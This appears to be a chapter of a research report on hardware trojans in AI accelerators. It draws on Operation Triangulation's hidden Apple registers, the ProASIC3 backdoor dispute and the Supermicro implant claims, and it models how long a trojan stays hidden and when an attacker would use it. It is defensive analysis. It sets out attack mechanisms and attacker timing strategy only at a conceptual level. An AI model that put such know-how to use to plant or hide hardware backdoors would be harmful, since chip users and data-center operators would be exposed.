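A register of this kind is a small storage location that controls a piece of hardware. It has an address, much like a location in memory, and software starts an operation by writing a value to that address. Apple's firmware contains files called device trees, which list the address ranges for each part of the chip. Most of the registers the spyware used were outside those ranges. Boris Larin of Kaspersky also searched Apple's public source code and the firmware for several parts of the chip, and found no reference to these registers.

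The registers let an attacker write to memory that the chip was supposed to protect. On most devices, an attacker who takes over the kernel has full control, according to an article quoted in *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024). Recent iPhones have an extra hardware barrier around the kernel's most sensitive memory, so taking over the rest of the kernel does not give an attacker full control. The attackers broke into the kernel through an ordinary software flaw, then used the registers to get past the barrier.

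The spyware was written for five generations of iPhone processor, from the A12 to the A16. Larin found the same feature in the M1, which Apple uses in Macs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2018 | First iPhones with the A12 go on sale |
| 2019 | Oldest traces of the spyware campaign |
| Late 2020 | First Macs with the M1 go on sale |
| Early 2023 | Kaspersky notices suspicious traffic |
| June 2023 | Kaspersky announces the campaign |
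| July 24, 2023 | Apple releases the fix in iOS 16.6 |
| December 27, 2023 | Kaspersky describes the hardware feature |

Apple stopped reporting unit sales in late 2018, soon after the A12 came out, so there is no official count of devices with these chips. Analysts generally estimate iPhone sales in that period at around 200 million a year or more. Even allowing for older models that stayed on sale, well over half a billion devices probably had the feature by the time of the fix. That is more than a hundred times the 4 million Hopper GPUs that Huang reported.

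### How Kaspersky caught the attackers

Kaspersky monitored the Wi-Fi network that its staff used for their phones. The suspicious traffic was encrypted, but the analysts could see where it went and when. Kaspersky reported that an infected phone contacted Apple's message servers, exchanged data with an unfamiliar server for less than a minute, and then began a longer session with another one. These sessions typically sent out a significant amount of data, according to Kaspersky (2023), the first public report on the campaign. The traffic stopped when the phone restarted.

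The analysts took months to trace this pattern to the attack software. Existing forensic tools did not work on phones with recent processors, so the analysts examined backups. They found log entries for a program that Apple had retired years earlier and that should not have been running. But the attackers had deleted the malicious messages, and an attempt to intercept a new one on a spare Mac failed.

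The analysts then routed traffic from previously infected phones through their own server and waited for the attackers to return. The spyware could not survive a restart, so the attackers had to keep reinfecting their targets, which gave the analysts more chances to capture the software. The analysts assumed the attackers could listen through the phones' microphones, so they discussed the investigation in person and sometimes put the phones in bags that block radio signals.

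Network monitoring exposed the spyware, but Larin found the registers only by studying the captured software and noticing which addresses it used. A company with less expertise might have replaced the phones and never learned about the hardware feature.

Even Kaspersky's analysts took more than a year to spot the traffic, as the log excerpts the company published include an infection from October 2021. Across all victims, the campaign lasted about four years and reached "dozens if not thousands" of iPhones, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Daring Fireball's *‘Triangulation’* (2023).

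The attackers may not have used the registers for all of that time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a later hacking kit that used them against iOS 14, which came out in September 2020, and used a different method against iOS 13. That could mean the attackers learned of the registers only in 2020 or later, although a kit assembled years afterward is weak evidence of when each part was first used.

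Apple (2023) released iOS 16.6 on July 24. It blocks the feature by adding the registers' addresses to a list that the operating system checks before it lets software reach them. Entries in this list normally have labels that explain what the addresses are for, but Apple obscured the labels for these. Apple could fix the problem in software because the attackers could reach the feature only through particular addresses. Such a fix would not work against a trojan that responds to ordinary data passing through an accelerator.

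### Why years of study missed the feature

Apple's chips had attracted far more outside attention than most accelerators. *The Apple GPU and the Impossible Bug* (Rosenzweig, 2022) describes a project that had been reverse-engineering the M1's graphics processor since late 2020 to write open-source drivers for it. The hidden registers belonged to the same graphics processor's coprocessor, or helper chip, according to Larin's analysis. Hector Martin, a hardware hacker, had already found that a flaw in a different M1 register lets two programs exchange data secretly, according to a blog post by Michael Tsai.

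These researchers probably missed the feature partly because outsiders learn much of what they know about Apple's hardware by watching Apple's own software operate it. After Larin knew where to look, he tried this on an M1, recording every access to a range of addresses that included most of the registers. macOS never used any of those registers, so anyone who relied on this method would have missed them, however many Macs they tested.

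Commercial teardowns would not have helped much either. A die photograph might show the circuits around the registers, but not which addresses the registers respond to or what they do. As with Fudan's cards, comparing the chip with its layout file would probably have found nothing.

Processors with the feature were on sale for almost five years before Apple's fix, and nobody is known to have published it from ordinary research in that time. This only loosely limits the exposure rate for a feature that nobody uses. At the rate of 0.2 per year assumed earlier, the chance of no exposure over that period (4.85 years, using rounded start and end dates) would be 38%. The chance falls below 5% only if the rate is above about 0.6 per year.

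### Where the feature came from

Larin and colleagues guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory used the feature for debugging or testing, or that someone had included it by mistake. They could not tell whether Apple had designed it or bought it from a supplier. They also could not explain how the attackers had learned to use it, since Apple's firmware never does. Each write had to include a short code calculated from the data, which they took to be a secret hash that kept out anyone who did not know the formula.

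On January 9, 2024, Martin, who publishes as marcan (2024), showed that it was an error-correcting code, which memory circuits store beside the data to detect and repair flipped bits. In his explanation, the feature gives engineers direct access to a cache, including its error-correcting bits, so that they can test whether the correction works. Larin and colleagues accepted this, partly because it also explained why the feature had behaved unreliably in one of their experiments.

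Martin also argued that the attackers did not need a leak to get the formula, because anyone with an M1 Mac could work it out by trying different values. He estimated that this would take seconds if the computer kept running between attempts, or days if it had to restart each time, at about seven seconds per restart. His test on a simulation of the hardware is enough to show that the number of attempts is manageable.

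But Larin and colleagues point out that, besides the formula, the attackers had to know that the feature existed, where all its registers were, what each one did, and in what order to use them. Martin's result makes discovery by experiment more plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

The information could also have leaked by accident. In 2019 Larin presented a similar weakness in PlayStation disc drives, which he found because older firmware still used registers that newer firmware had abandoned. Apple might likewise have mentioned the feature in one release and deleted the mention later. But Larin doubts that any firmware sold to the public ever used the feature, and nobody has identified such a release. An insider or a stolen document could also have been the source, but there is no public evidence of either.

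Knowing who the attackers were would not show how they learned of the registers. The Russian government blamed the United States and alleged that it had hacked thousands of phones, while Apple denied the claims and Kaspersky named no one, according to The Record. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that the later Coruna kit may have begun as an American tool. Even if so, a government could have learned of the registers by experiment, from an insider or from a document.

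### The risk added by each use

The exposure rate can be split into the risk while a trojan lies dormant and the risk each time the attacker uses it:

λ = λ₀ + u × q

Here λ₀ is the exposure rate without deliberate use, u is the number of uses per year, and q is the chance that one use leads to exposure. q is high only if victims are likely to notice the attack, trace it to the chip and publish convincing evidence.

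The table uses an assumed λ₀ of 0.02 per year. The assumed chance that a use leads to exposure is 1 in 1,000 in the second column and 1 in 100 in the third, because the victim there is more watchful.

| Uses per year | Exposed in five years, ordinary victim | Exposed in five years, watchful victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 14% | 45% |
| 100 | 45% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

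Operation Triangulation gives only a rough idea of q. If the attackers infected 50 phones ten times each before the registers became public, there was one exposure in 500 uses, or 0.2%. With 5,000 phones, the rate would be one in 50,000. The real average for such attacks is probably lower than either figure, because campaigns that nobody catches are missing from the record.

The chance of discovery also changes over time. Kaspersky missed its early infections, but once its analysts recognized the pattern, each new attempt helped them investigate. An attacker who does not know that a victim has started watching may greatly underestimate the risk of the next attempt.

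Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) found that a later attack kit contains an updated version of the Triangulation code that exploits the kernel flaw and the registers. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote both versions. Google captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it against selected targets. Google collected a few more pieces that summer, when a suspected Russian espionage group used the kit on hacked Ukrainian websites. Google got the complete kit only at the end of the year, after criminals had put it on many fake Chinese financial websites.

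This fits the idea that heavier use brings more exposure, but there were other differences besides the number of attacks. By late 2025 Google already knew what the kit's code looked like, and the criminals had carelessly left a version online that included the developers' internal names.

Exposure did not end the attacks either, because many people had not updated their phones. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an advertising operation that spread kits from the Coruna family and another family between May and November 2026. Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation and found that it targeted more than 47 countries.

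### What monitoring in an AI data center could notice

Kaspersky's monitoring worked because it was outside the phones, where the spyware could not alter the records. A data center can likewise monitor its accelerators from outside through its network switches, which usually contain different chips. The trojan's behavior determines what the switches could reveal.

A trojan that leaks data has to send it out of the data center. A training cluster needs few outside connections, so its operator can block or investigate unfamiliar destinations. Accelerators that serve a chatbot are harder to monitor because their servers constantly send data to many customers. In one of Kaspersky's log excerpts, a browser process on an infected phone had sent about 750 megabytes over Wi-Fi, almost ten times as much as it received. That is a lot for a phone, but a data center's 100-gigabit connection can carry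 it in 0.06 seconds.

The amount of data the attacker wants also matters. The following table compares a 256-bit encryption key with one terabyte of model weights, the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

| Speed of the leak | Time to send the key | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1 megabit per second | Less than a millisecond | 3 months |
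| 100 megabits per second | Less than a millisecond | 22 hours |

Monitoring traffic volume could therefore make it hard to steal a whole model unnoticed, but it would do almost nothing to protect a key.

A trojan that corrupts calculations might leave no trace in network records, because a wrong number takes up as much space as a right one. The operator would have to detect it by checking results, and checks against accelerators of the same model could miss it. If a trojan shut down thousands of accelerators at once, the operator would notice the shutdown immediately, but the damage would already be done, and engineers might first blame a software update or the power supply.

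Records of the chips' inputs could be more useful than records of their outputs. If an attacker activates the trojan with a particular request or piece of training data, an operator that keeps its inputs may still have the trigger. Engineers could replay the suspicious input on a different chip design and compare the results, and other laboratories could repeat the test on their own accelerators. Kaspersky had no such archive and had to wait for the attackers to send the malicious message again. But AI companies may delete customers' requests for privacy reasons, and even a complete archive would help only if someone had reason to suspect a particular input.

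## Disputed findings: the Actel ProASIC3 chip and the Supermicro servers

Other researchers could check the findings about Fudan's cards and Apple's processors on devices they already owned. Two earlier reports led to longer arguments. In 2012 two researchers in England reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a chip from the American company Actel, but the manufacturer denied that it was a backdoor. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to servers from the American company Supermicro, but nobody has publicly shown one of those chips.

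### What the researchers found in the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA, a chip that customers load with their own circuit designs, which competitors might want to steal. Actel launched the chip in 2005, according to eeNews Europe, and told customers that nobody could read a design back out because the chip had no circuitry for doing so.

Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported a backdoor in Actel's ProASIC3. Sergei Skorobogatov worked at the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods at Quo Vadis Labs, a London company that owned the measuring technique they used. Like Teuwen with Fudan's cards, they sent the chip commands instead of opening it. They learned the normal commands from files produced by Actel's design software, then tried the others through JTAG, a standard port for testing chips. Many undocumented commands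 had an effect, and one required a 128-bit key.

A chip's power consumption changes slightly with the data it handles, so measuring it can show whether part of a guessed key is right, which makes it possible to find a 128-bit key without the impossible task of trying every value. Actel had suppressed these changes around this key so well that Skorobogatov and Woods estimated a search with standard equipment would take about 2,000 years. Their sensor removed most of the noise by comparing each signal with the previous one and measuring a much narrower band of frequencies. With it, they recovered the key in about a day, and the entire scan of the chip took two weeks.

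With the key, the researchers could read out a customer's design and overwrite protected memory. They also recovered a design from a chip they had erased, by combining the key with other hidden functions. They found the same access in Actel's Igloo, Fusion and SmartFusion chips.

Despite the paper's title, the researchers tested the industrial version of the chip, because the military version isn't on public sale. In *Research project*, his online log of the work, Skorobogatov says all versions use the same die and differ only in testing and approval. If so, the military version has the same access.

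The public learned of the access about seven years after the chip's launch. At the exposure rate of 0.2 per year assumed earlier, a feature would have a 25% chance of staying hidden that long.

### Backdoor or test function

Microsemi, which had bought Actel in 2010, responded on May 31, 2012, describing the hidden function as an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis. According to eeNews Europe, the company said the facility was disabled in every chip it shipped and could be opened in a customer-programmed chip only with the customer's own passcode. SecurityWeek pointed out that this response did not establish what kind of chip the researchers had tested.

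The researchers answered that the passcode protected the function only if the customer also set a special fuse that Actel didn't tell customers about. According to Computerwoche, they added that their technique could recover the passcode within hours anyway.

The best-known critic was Robert Graham of the security firm Errata Security. Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) argues that designers routinely build debugging functions into chips, leave them there because changing a finished design is expensive, and may lock the riskier ones with a key. Graham thought Actel probably knew about the function and regarded it as a debugging feature. But four days later, in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), he called Microsemi's response dishonest because it ignored the main finding, which was that the researchers had read out a design that Actel had said nobody could read.

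Part of the disagreement was about the word "backdoor." Skorobogatov and Woods accepted that most chips have undocumented test commands. They called this one a backdoor because it gave access to a customer's protected design, a definition that doesn't depend on why Actel built it. They also argued that Actel built it deliberately, because they found traces of it in the company's design software and the chip protected the backdoor's key as carefully as the customer's passcode. This is good evidence that it wasn't an accident, but engineers also build test functions deliberately.

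In September 2012 Skorobogatov wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. Both sides therefore agreed that the hidden function existed and came from Actel's own design, but they still disagreed about how well a customer's settings could block it. No public evidence shows that Actel meant it for spying or theft.

Many early reports nevertheless blamed China. In 2011 the researchers had sent government officials a letter about an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer." The text is still on Skorobogatov's university page. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies ever having blamed China and names Actel as the manufacturer that inserted the backdoor. Graham held the researchers responsible for the confusion, and their letter is easy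 to misread. They also asked for more funding in it, which gave readers a reason to suspect exaggeration.

### The alleged chips on Supermicro's boards

Supermicro makes server parts, including motherboards. On October 4, 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips in equipment used by almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon (Krebs, 2018).

Someone allegedly added a separate part to the Supermicro circuit boards rather than altering the silicon of a chip, so this wouldn't be a hardware trojan as defined here. An added part should also be much easier to find than a few altered cells among billions of transistors, because an inspector can compare a photograph or X-ray of the board with its design.

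Bloomberg said that it had conducted more than 100 interviews and that 17 people had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks," according to Fortune (2018). That wording leaves unclear how many of the 17 knew about the hardware and whether any had seen an implant.

The companies' denials were unusually specific. Apple (2018) said it had never found a malicious chip in a server, had not contacted the FBI about one and was under no gag order. It suggested that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident involving an infected driver on one Supermicro server in an Apple laboratory. AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* denied that Amazon had found modified hardware in any of its data centers or at Elemental, a company it bought in 2015. It also said the only outside security review of Elemental had found no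 modified chips. These denials are stronger evidence than silence would have been, because a company bound to secrecy could have declined to comment.

Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its boards. In a letter to customers dated December 11, 2018, it said that the firm had tested a representative sample, including the type of board shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware (Supermicro, 2018). *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) cites a source who identified the firm as Nardello & Co and said it had also checked software and design files. Supermicro didn't release the firm's report, according to Fortune (2018).

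The value of this audit depends on what share of the boards had supposedly been altered. If every board of one type had an implant, inspecting a single board of that type would reveal it. But if only one board in 1,000 did, a random sample of 100 would miss the implants about 90% of the time. Supermicro's letter doesn't give the sample size.

Bloomberg published a second story on February 12, 2021, which described three incidents, according to Vumetric (2021). In 2010 the Defense Department supposedly found thousands of computers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start a server. In 2014 Intel found that hackers had entered its network through a server that fetched malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015 the FBI warned several companies.

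The second story could be largely true without confirming the first, because neither malware from an update site nor hidden startup code is an added chip. The trade press confused hidden code with added chips. DatacenterDynamics attributed the 2010 incident to "secret chips" on Supermicro boards, whereas Vumetric mentioned only hidden code.

Supermicro (2021) rejected the new story and quoted the National Security Agency, which said it could not confirm that the incident described to it had ever occurred. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, reports that Bloomberg never retracted the first story and that the second relied heavily on anonymous or secondhand sources. He quotes the security researcher Matt Tait, who thought this sourcing was too weak to outweigh so many blunt denials and urged Bloomberg to publish any documents it had.

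As of December 2026, no one has publicly produced a specimen of the implant. Within two months of the first story, Schneier (2018) argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* that if the chip had been installed in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared. A rough calculation supports him. If 30 owners of altered boards had checked them after reading the story, and each had a 10% chance of finding the implant and publishing it, the chance that none of them would have done so is about 4%. The argument is weaker if the spies altered only a few boards and the owners quietly destroyed them.

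### From discovery to exposure

A finding generally needs five things before the people who use a chip can rely on it:

| What is needed | ProASIC3 | Supermicro |
|---|---|---|
| A specimen | Anyone could buy the chip | No public example |
| A method others can repeat | Published, but with specialized equipment | None published |
| A second laboratory | Microsemi confirmed the test interface | The hired firm found nothing |
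| A way to tell malice from error | None | No specimen to judge |
| A finder willing to publish | Yes, after a delay | The supposed finders denied it |

The main weakness of the ProASIC3 case is that no independent laboratory appears to have published a replication. Microsemi said it could not check the key extraction because it didn't have the researchers' equipment. The researchers replied that their patent described the technique. But Skorobogatov writes on his page that anyone who wants to know more must sign a strict confidentiality agreement, that export controls apply and that private individuals cannot have the technology. The manufacturer's confirmation partly makes up for the lack of replication, although the public knows of that confirmation mainly through Skorobogatov.

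A second laboratory can confirm what a circuit does, but not why somebody put it there. Design records would be better evidence of intent. If the circuit is on the chip but not in the layout file, that would point to tampering after the hand-off to the manufacturer. If the circuit is in the original code and an engineer can produce an old test plan that uses it, it is more likely to be a test function, though a malicious designer could also have written the test plan.

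Other laboratories could check their own chips for a claimed fleet-wide trojan, but only if the accuser published the trojan's location or the command that reveals it. China's allegations about Nvidia's H20 included neither.

### Finders who keep quiet

A vendor has the most to lose from publication. Skorobogatov and Woods point out that nobody can patch the ProASIC3's hidden access, so removing it would mean redesigning the chip and replacing the ones already in use. The vendor of an accelerator with a trojan would face the same problem. Its engineers might also believe that a suspicious circuit was only a forgotten test function and that announcing it would cause needless alarm.

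A laboratory under contract may not be free to publish. Supermicro commissioned the examination of its boards and decided how much of the results to release. Menn's source said customers could ask for more detail, but that doesn't let outside experts check the work. If a contractor found a trojan in an accelerator, the public might depend on the client to announce it.

An intelligence service that finds a flaw might prefer to use it rather than disclose it. The access in the ProASIC3 could have helped a service copy the design from captured equipment, although there is no public evidence that any did. According to Vumetric, Bloomberg's second story alleged that US officials had known for years about attacks through Supermicro's products, and had kept quiet to study them while preparing defenses.

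Officials can also delay a finder who wants to publish. According to Skorobogatov's log, he and the project's sponsor briefed a government department in August 2011. Soon afterward they were asked to withhold their results while other departments discussed the possible impact, and they agreed. Even a published finding may not protect anyone until people notice it. A draft on hardware security went onto his university page in November 2011, but the alarm began only on May 28, 2012, when someone posted a link to early drafts on Reddit.

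### The effect on the arithmetic

If inspectors discover a hidden trojan at a rate of D per year, and each discovery leads to accepted public evidence with probability q, the exposure rate is

λ = q × D

The earlier example, with λ = 0.2 and an even chance of convincing publication, corresponds to D = 0.4.

The formula assumes that every finder decides separately whether to publish. If the same vendor's confidentiality agreement binds them all, later discoveries don't add new chances of publication. The chance of exposure is then q × (1 − exp(−DT)), which is never more than q. The following table uses D = 0.4 and T = 5 years, which give an 86% chance of discovery.

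| q | Exposed, finders decide separately | Exposed, all finders decide alike | Someone knows, if still unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 86% | 0% |
| 50% | 63% | 43% | 63% |
| 25% | 39% | 22% | 78% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% | 83% |

The last column applies when each finder decides separately whether to disclose the trojan. If q is 50% and a trojan is still unexposed after five years, somebody has probably found it and kept quiet.

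Delaying publication reduces the chance of exposure less than permanent silence does. If every finder waited nine months before publishing, roughly the time between the ProASIC3 briefing and the Reddit post, the chance of exposure within five years at λ = 0.2 would fall from 63% to 57%.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose laboratories inspect 1,000 chip models, one of which contains a trojan. They have a 50% chance of recognizing it, but they mistake a harmless feature for a trojan in 1% of the clean models. They would make an average of about ten false accusations and 0.5 correct ones, so an accusation would have only about a 5% chance of being right.

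Confirmation by other laboratories improves these odds. If a second laboratory confirms 90% of real trojans and rejects 90% of false alarms, an accusation it confirms has a 31% chance of being right. Confirmation by a third such laboratory raises the chance to 80%. This assumes that the laboratories err independently. If they all regard an undocumented test function as proof of malice, their agreement does not make the accusation more likely to be right.

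Repeated false alarms would also make a real trojan harder to expose. If they cut the chance that others accept a discovery from 50% to 10%, the chance of exposure within five years would drop from 63% to 18%, even with the same number of inspections. Careful laboratories might then wait for stronger proof before publishing, which would give the attacker more time.

Inspectors can limit this damage by reporting what a circuit does separately from who they think put it there. Graham accepted that Skorobogatov and Woods had read out the protected design, and he called the result very important, but he spent most of his two posts on China and the military.

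## How many hidden years an attacker needs

A trojan has to stay hidden until the attacker has achieved their goal. An attacker who wants to ruin a training run soon after a chip goes on sale needs about a year of secrecy. One who wants to spy on the chip's users for as long as they run it could need nine years.

### From insertion to retirement

At tape-out, the designer hands the finished layout to the foundry. Jensen Huang said in August 2025 that the chips for Nvidia's next platform, Rubin, had reached this stage, and Nvidia planned volume production for 2026. About a year can therefore pass between tape-out and large shipments. A trojan inserted during design must also go undetected for the rest of the design work.

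The following timeline is for a chip like the H100. The dates before the first shipment are rough estimates.

| Event | Years from first shipment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan enters during design | −2 | Design takes a year or longer |
| Tape-out | −1 | Nvidia's schedule for Rubin |
| First shipments | 0 | Late 2022 for the H100 |
| Most deliveries complete | 3 | Huang's count of Hopper sales runs to October 2025 |
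| Last frontier model trained on the chip | 4 | Epoch AI's median of 3.9 years |
| Last chips retire | 6 to 9 | Epoch AI's estimate of three to six years in service |

Before the first shipment, outsiders cannot open a chip, but the designer's engineers test the design intensively. A trojan added early has to get past those tests, although one added at the foundry avoids most of them.

If λ is constant, the chance of staying hidden for six years is exp(−6λ). For this to be at least 80%, λ can be no higher than −ln(0.8)/6 = 0.037, or about 3.7% a year. The table gives the limit on λ for other levels of confidence and other periods, counted from the first shipment.

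| Aim | Hidden years | λ for a 50% chance | λ for an 80% chance | λ for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single use soon after deployment | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Sabotage held for a crisis | 6 | 0.12 | 0.037 | 0.009 |
| Espionage until the last chips retire | 9 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

The attacker can tolerate a higher λ than these limits if inspectors may share a blind spot. If there is a 50% chance that no inspector's method can detect the trojan, the attacker still has an 80% chance of six hidden years with λ as high as 0.085 in the cases where detection is possible.

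Espionage needs the longest secrecy, but it also loses the least if the trojan is discovered, because the attacker keeps whatever the trojan has already collected. At λ = 0.2, the trojan would have only a 17% chance of staying hidden for all nine years, but on average it would stay hidden for just over four of them. Spying also adds to the risk of discovery, as it did for the attackers who used Apple's hidden registers.

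An attacker who is saving the trojan for a crisis gets nothing if someone exposes it first or if no crisis comes before the chips are retired. Suppose suitable crises occur at a rate of 0.1 per year, or one every ten years on average. Even if nobody could ever find the trojan, the chance of a crisis within six years would be only 45%. The risk of discovery lowers the attacker's chance to 41% at λ = 0.037 and to 28% at λ = 0.2, so in this example it matters less than the risk that no crisis comes.

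### When to use a secret tool

Many attackers could use a trojan more than once, but each use may give it away. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when it pays to take that risk. They had software attacks in mind, but the reasoning also applies to a trojan. It uses these quantities:

- Persistence, P, is the chance that the tool will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it this year.
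- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it.
- The stakes, s, are how much a use would be worth this year. The attacker knows this year's stakes, but only the probabilities for later years.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest stakes at which the attacker will use the tool. (T stands for years elsewhere, but not in this model.)
- G(T) is the average gain from a use when the attacker follows that threshold.
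- The discount rate, w, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today, typically 0.9.

The value of the tool, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

If the stakes reach the threshold, the attacker gains G(T) and keeps the tool with probability S. Otherwise the attacker gains nothing this year and keeps it with probability P. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

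In Axelrod and Iliev's main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. With T = 3, four of the six values reach the threshold, so Pr(s ≥ T) is 2/3, and those four values average 4.5. The numerator is therefore 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. With P = 0.9, S = 0.45 and w = 0.9, the denominator is (1 − 0.81) + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.46, so the value is 3/0.46 = 6.52.

If only exposure can disable an unused trojan, its persistence P is the chance that it goes a year without being exposed, or exp(−λ). A persistence of 0.9 means λ = 0.105, and the limit of 3.7% a year means P = 0.963. The next table uses Axelrod and Iliev's values, with S always half of P.

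| Persistence P | Equivalent λ | Best threshold | Value of the tool | Chance of use in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 | 3.66 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2, narrowly | 4.52 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 3 | 5.77 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 3 | 6.52 | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 4 | 7.69 | 50% |

With a persistence of 0.1, the tool will probably be useless next year, so the attacker should use it now, however low the stakes. With a persistence of 1, an unused tool is never lost, so the attacker can wait for a better opportunity. High stealth favors earlier use, because an attacker who will probably keep the tool after using it has less reason to save it. At a persistence of 0.8, the best stakes threshold for using the tool falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

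Waiting is also more worthwhile when a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six rolls are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and P and S stay at 0.9 and 0.45, the attacker should act only on the top two, which doubles the average wait from one and a half years to three. An attacker whose trojan could shut down a rival's data centers in a war would have three reasons to wait. The stakes would be very uneven, persistence would probably be high, and stealth would be low because everyone would notice the shutdown.

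Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four real cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four undisclosed software flaws and would have lost part of its function if someone had fixed any one of them. Its persistence was therefore probably low, but its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Under the model, such a tool is best used early, as the attackers apparently did. China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 fits the model less well. China's control of the market could have lasted for years, but using it in a dispute over a detained fishing captain prompted other countries to invest in their own production. Axelrod and Iliev interpreted all four cases after the fact, without measured values for P or S, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

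A potential attacker may be saving its best tools for a more important occasion, so defenders can infer little about what it could do from a lack of attacks in quiet times.

### When the model's assumptions fail

The formula has no end date, but accelerators wear out and become obsolete, so the attacker's best threshold falls as retirement approaches. With P = 0.963 and S half of that, the formula gives a best threshold of 4. If all the chips retire after six years, a year-by-year calculation gives 3 at the start, 2 when two years are left and 1 in the last year. If such an attacker exists, an aging fleet could be at greater risk of a minor attack than a new fleet.

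The model also assumes that the attacker knows P. Axelrod and Iliev suggest estimating it from past experience and cite the browsers Chrome and Firefox, where other people independently found only 3% to 5% of known flaws over three years. At that rate, a flaw would have a 90% to 94% chance of lasting six years. But nobody has comparable data for trojans in chips, and the attacker cannot safely ask a laboratory how good its methods are.

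Uncertainty about λ makes the outcome harder to predict, but not necessarily worse for the attacker. Suppose the attacker thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.2. The chance of six hidden years is 94% at the low rate and 30% at the high rate, so the overall chance is 62%. Using the average of the two rates would give 53%. Each year without exposure also makes the low rate more likely.

However, the attacker can't be sure a trojan still works just because nobody has publicly exposed it. A government that secretly discovered the trojan could feed it false data or replace the chips in its most sensitive systems. Axelrod and Iliev compare their problem to using a double agent, whom the enemy may already have identified. They treat secret discovery as the loss of the tool, but the attacker could lose more by continuing to trust it.

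The model also leaves out most of the losses that exposure could cause. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that it has no separate term for losses, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany learned of the alleged bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Axelrod and Iliev say the gains should account for such losses, but their numerical examples include none.

The results for the example with P = 0.9 and S = 0.45 change considerably if the attacker loses points when the trojan is exposed, whether or not it has done anything. With a loss of 5 points, the best threshold rises from 3 to 4 and the value falls from 6.52 to 2.2. With a loss of 10 points, the value is negative at every threshold, so the attacker would have been better off not inserting the trojan.

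A foundry or chip designer that took part could lose most of its business if the trojan were discovered. A foreign intelligence service that bribed one employee might lose little, particularly if investigators could not tell who had paid.

Paulson and Griffin's own model subtracts losses from gains in every year after the first use. If both stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should use the tool immediately or never. Paulson and Griffin then let the gains vary at random and simulated 10,000 cases over ten time steps. The best time to use the tool was usually the last step when the variations were small, but much earlier when they were large. However, they picked the best time after seeing how each case turned out, which a real attacker could not do.

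### How long software flaws stay hidden

The best survival data come from RAND's study of undisclosed software flaws. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, got their data from a private group that they call BUSBY, which had found most of the flaws itself and kept them secret. For 127 of its exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, they could estimate how long the flaw stayed unknown to the public after the group found it:

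| Measure | Years |
|---|---|
| A quarter of flaws are public after | 1.5 |
| Half are public after | 5.1 |
| Three quarters are public after | 9.5 |
| Average life | 6.9 (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8) |

Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the average life of 6.9 years depends on a statistical model that extends the curve. The model assumes that flaws become public at a constant rate, and it fits the data fairly well. It predicts that a quarter of the flaws would become public within 2.0 years and three quarters within 9.6 years, close to the observed 1.5 and 9.5 years. Slightly more flaws became public early than the model predicts.

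The average life of 6.9 years doesn't fit the study's other main finding, that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of a stockpile of flaws in a year. At a constant rate, that would mean an average life of about 17 years. An attacker's chance of six hidden years is 42% if the average life is 6.9 years and 70% if it is 17, both below 80%.

The average life is a better basis for a rate than the 5.7%, and it gives about 0.145 a year for flaws of this kind. The 5.7% is the median of yearly results that varied widely, so one or two years with many discoveries would barely affect it. It also comes from a larger group of 192 exploits, including some whose flaws had disappeared in a rewrite of the software and some whose status was unknown. These counted as part of the stockpile but not as discoveries, which lowered the percentage. Flaws that BUSBY found late in a year also had less than a year to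 become public.

Even that rate may not apply to silicon. BUSBY's researchers and others told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because programmers change the code for reasons unrelated to the flaw, usually without noticing it. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues found in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. An H100 keeps the same circuits until its owner retires it, so an update won't accidentally remove the trojan.

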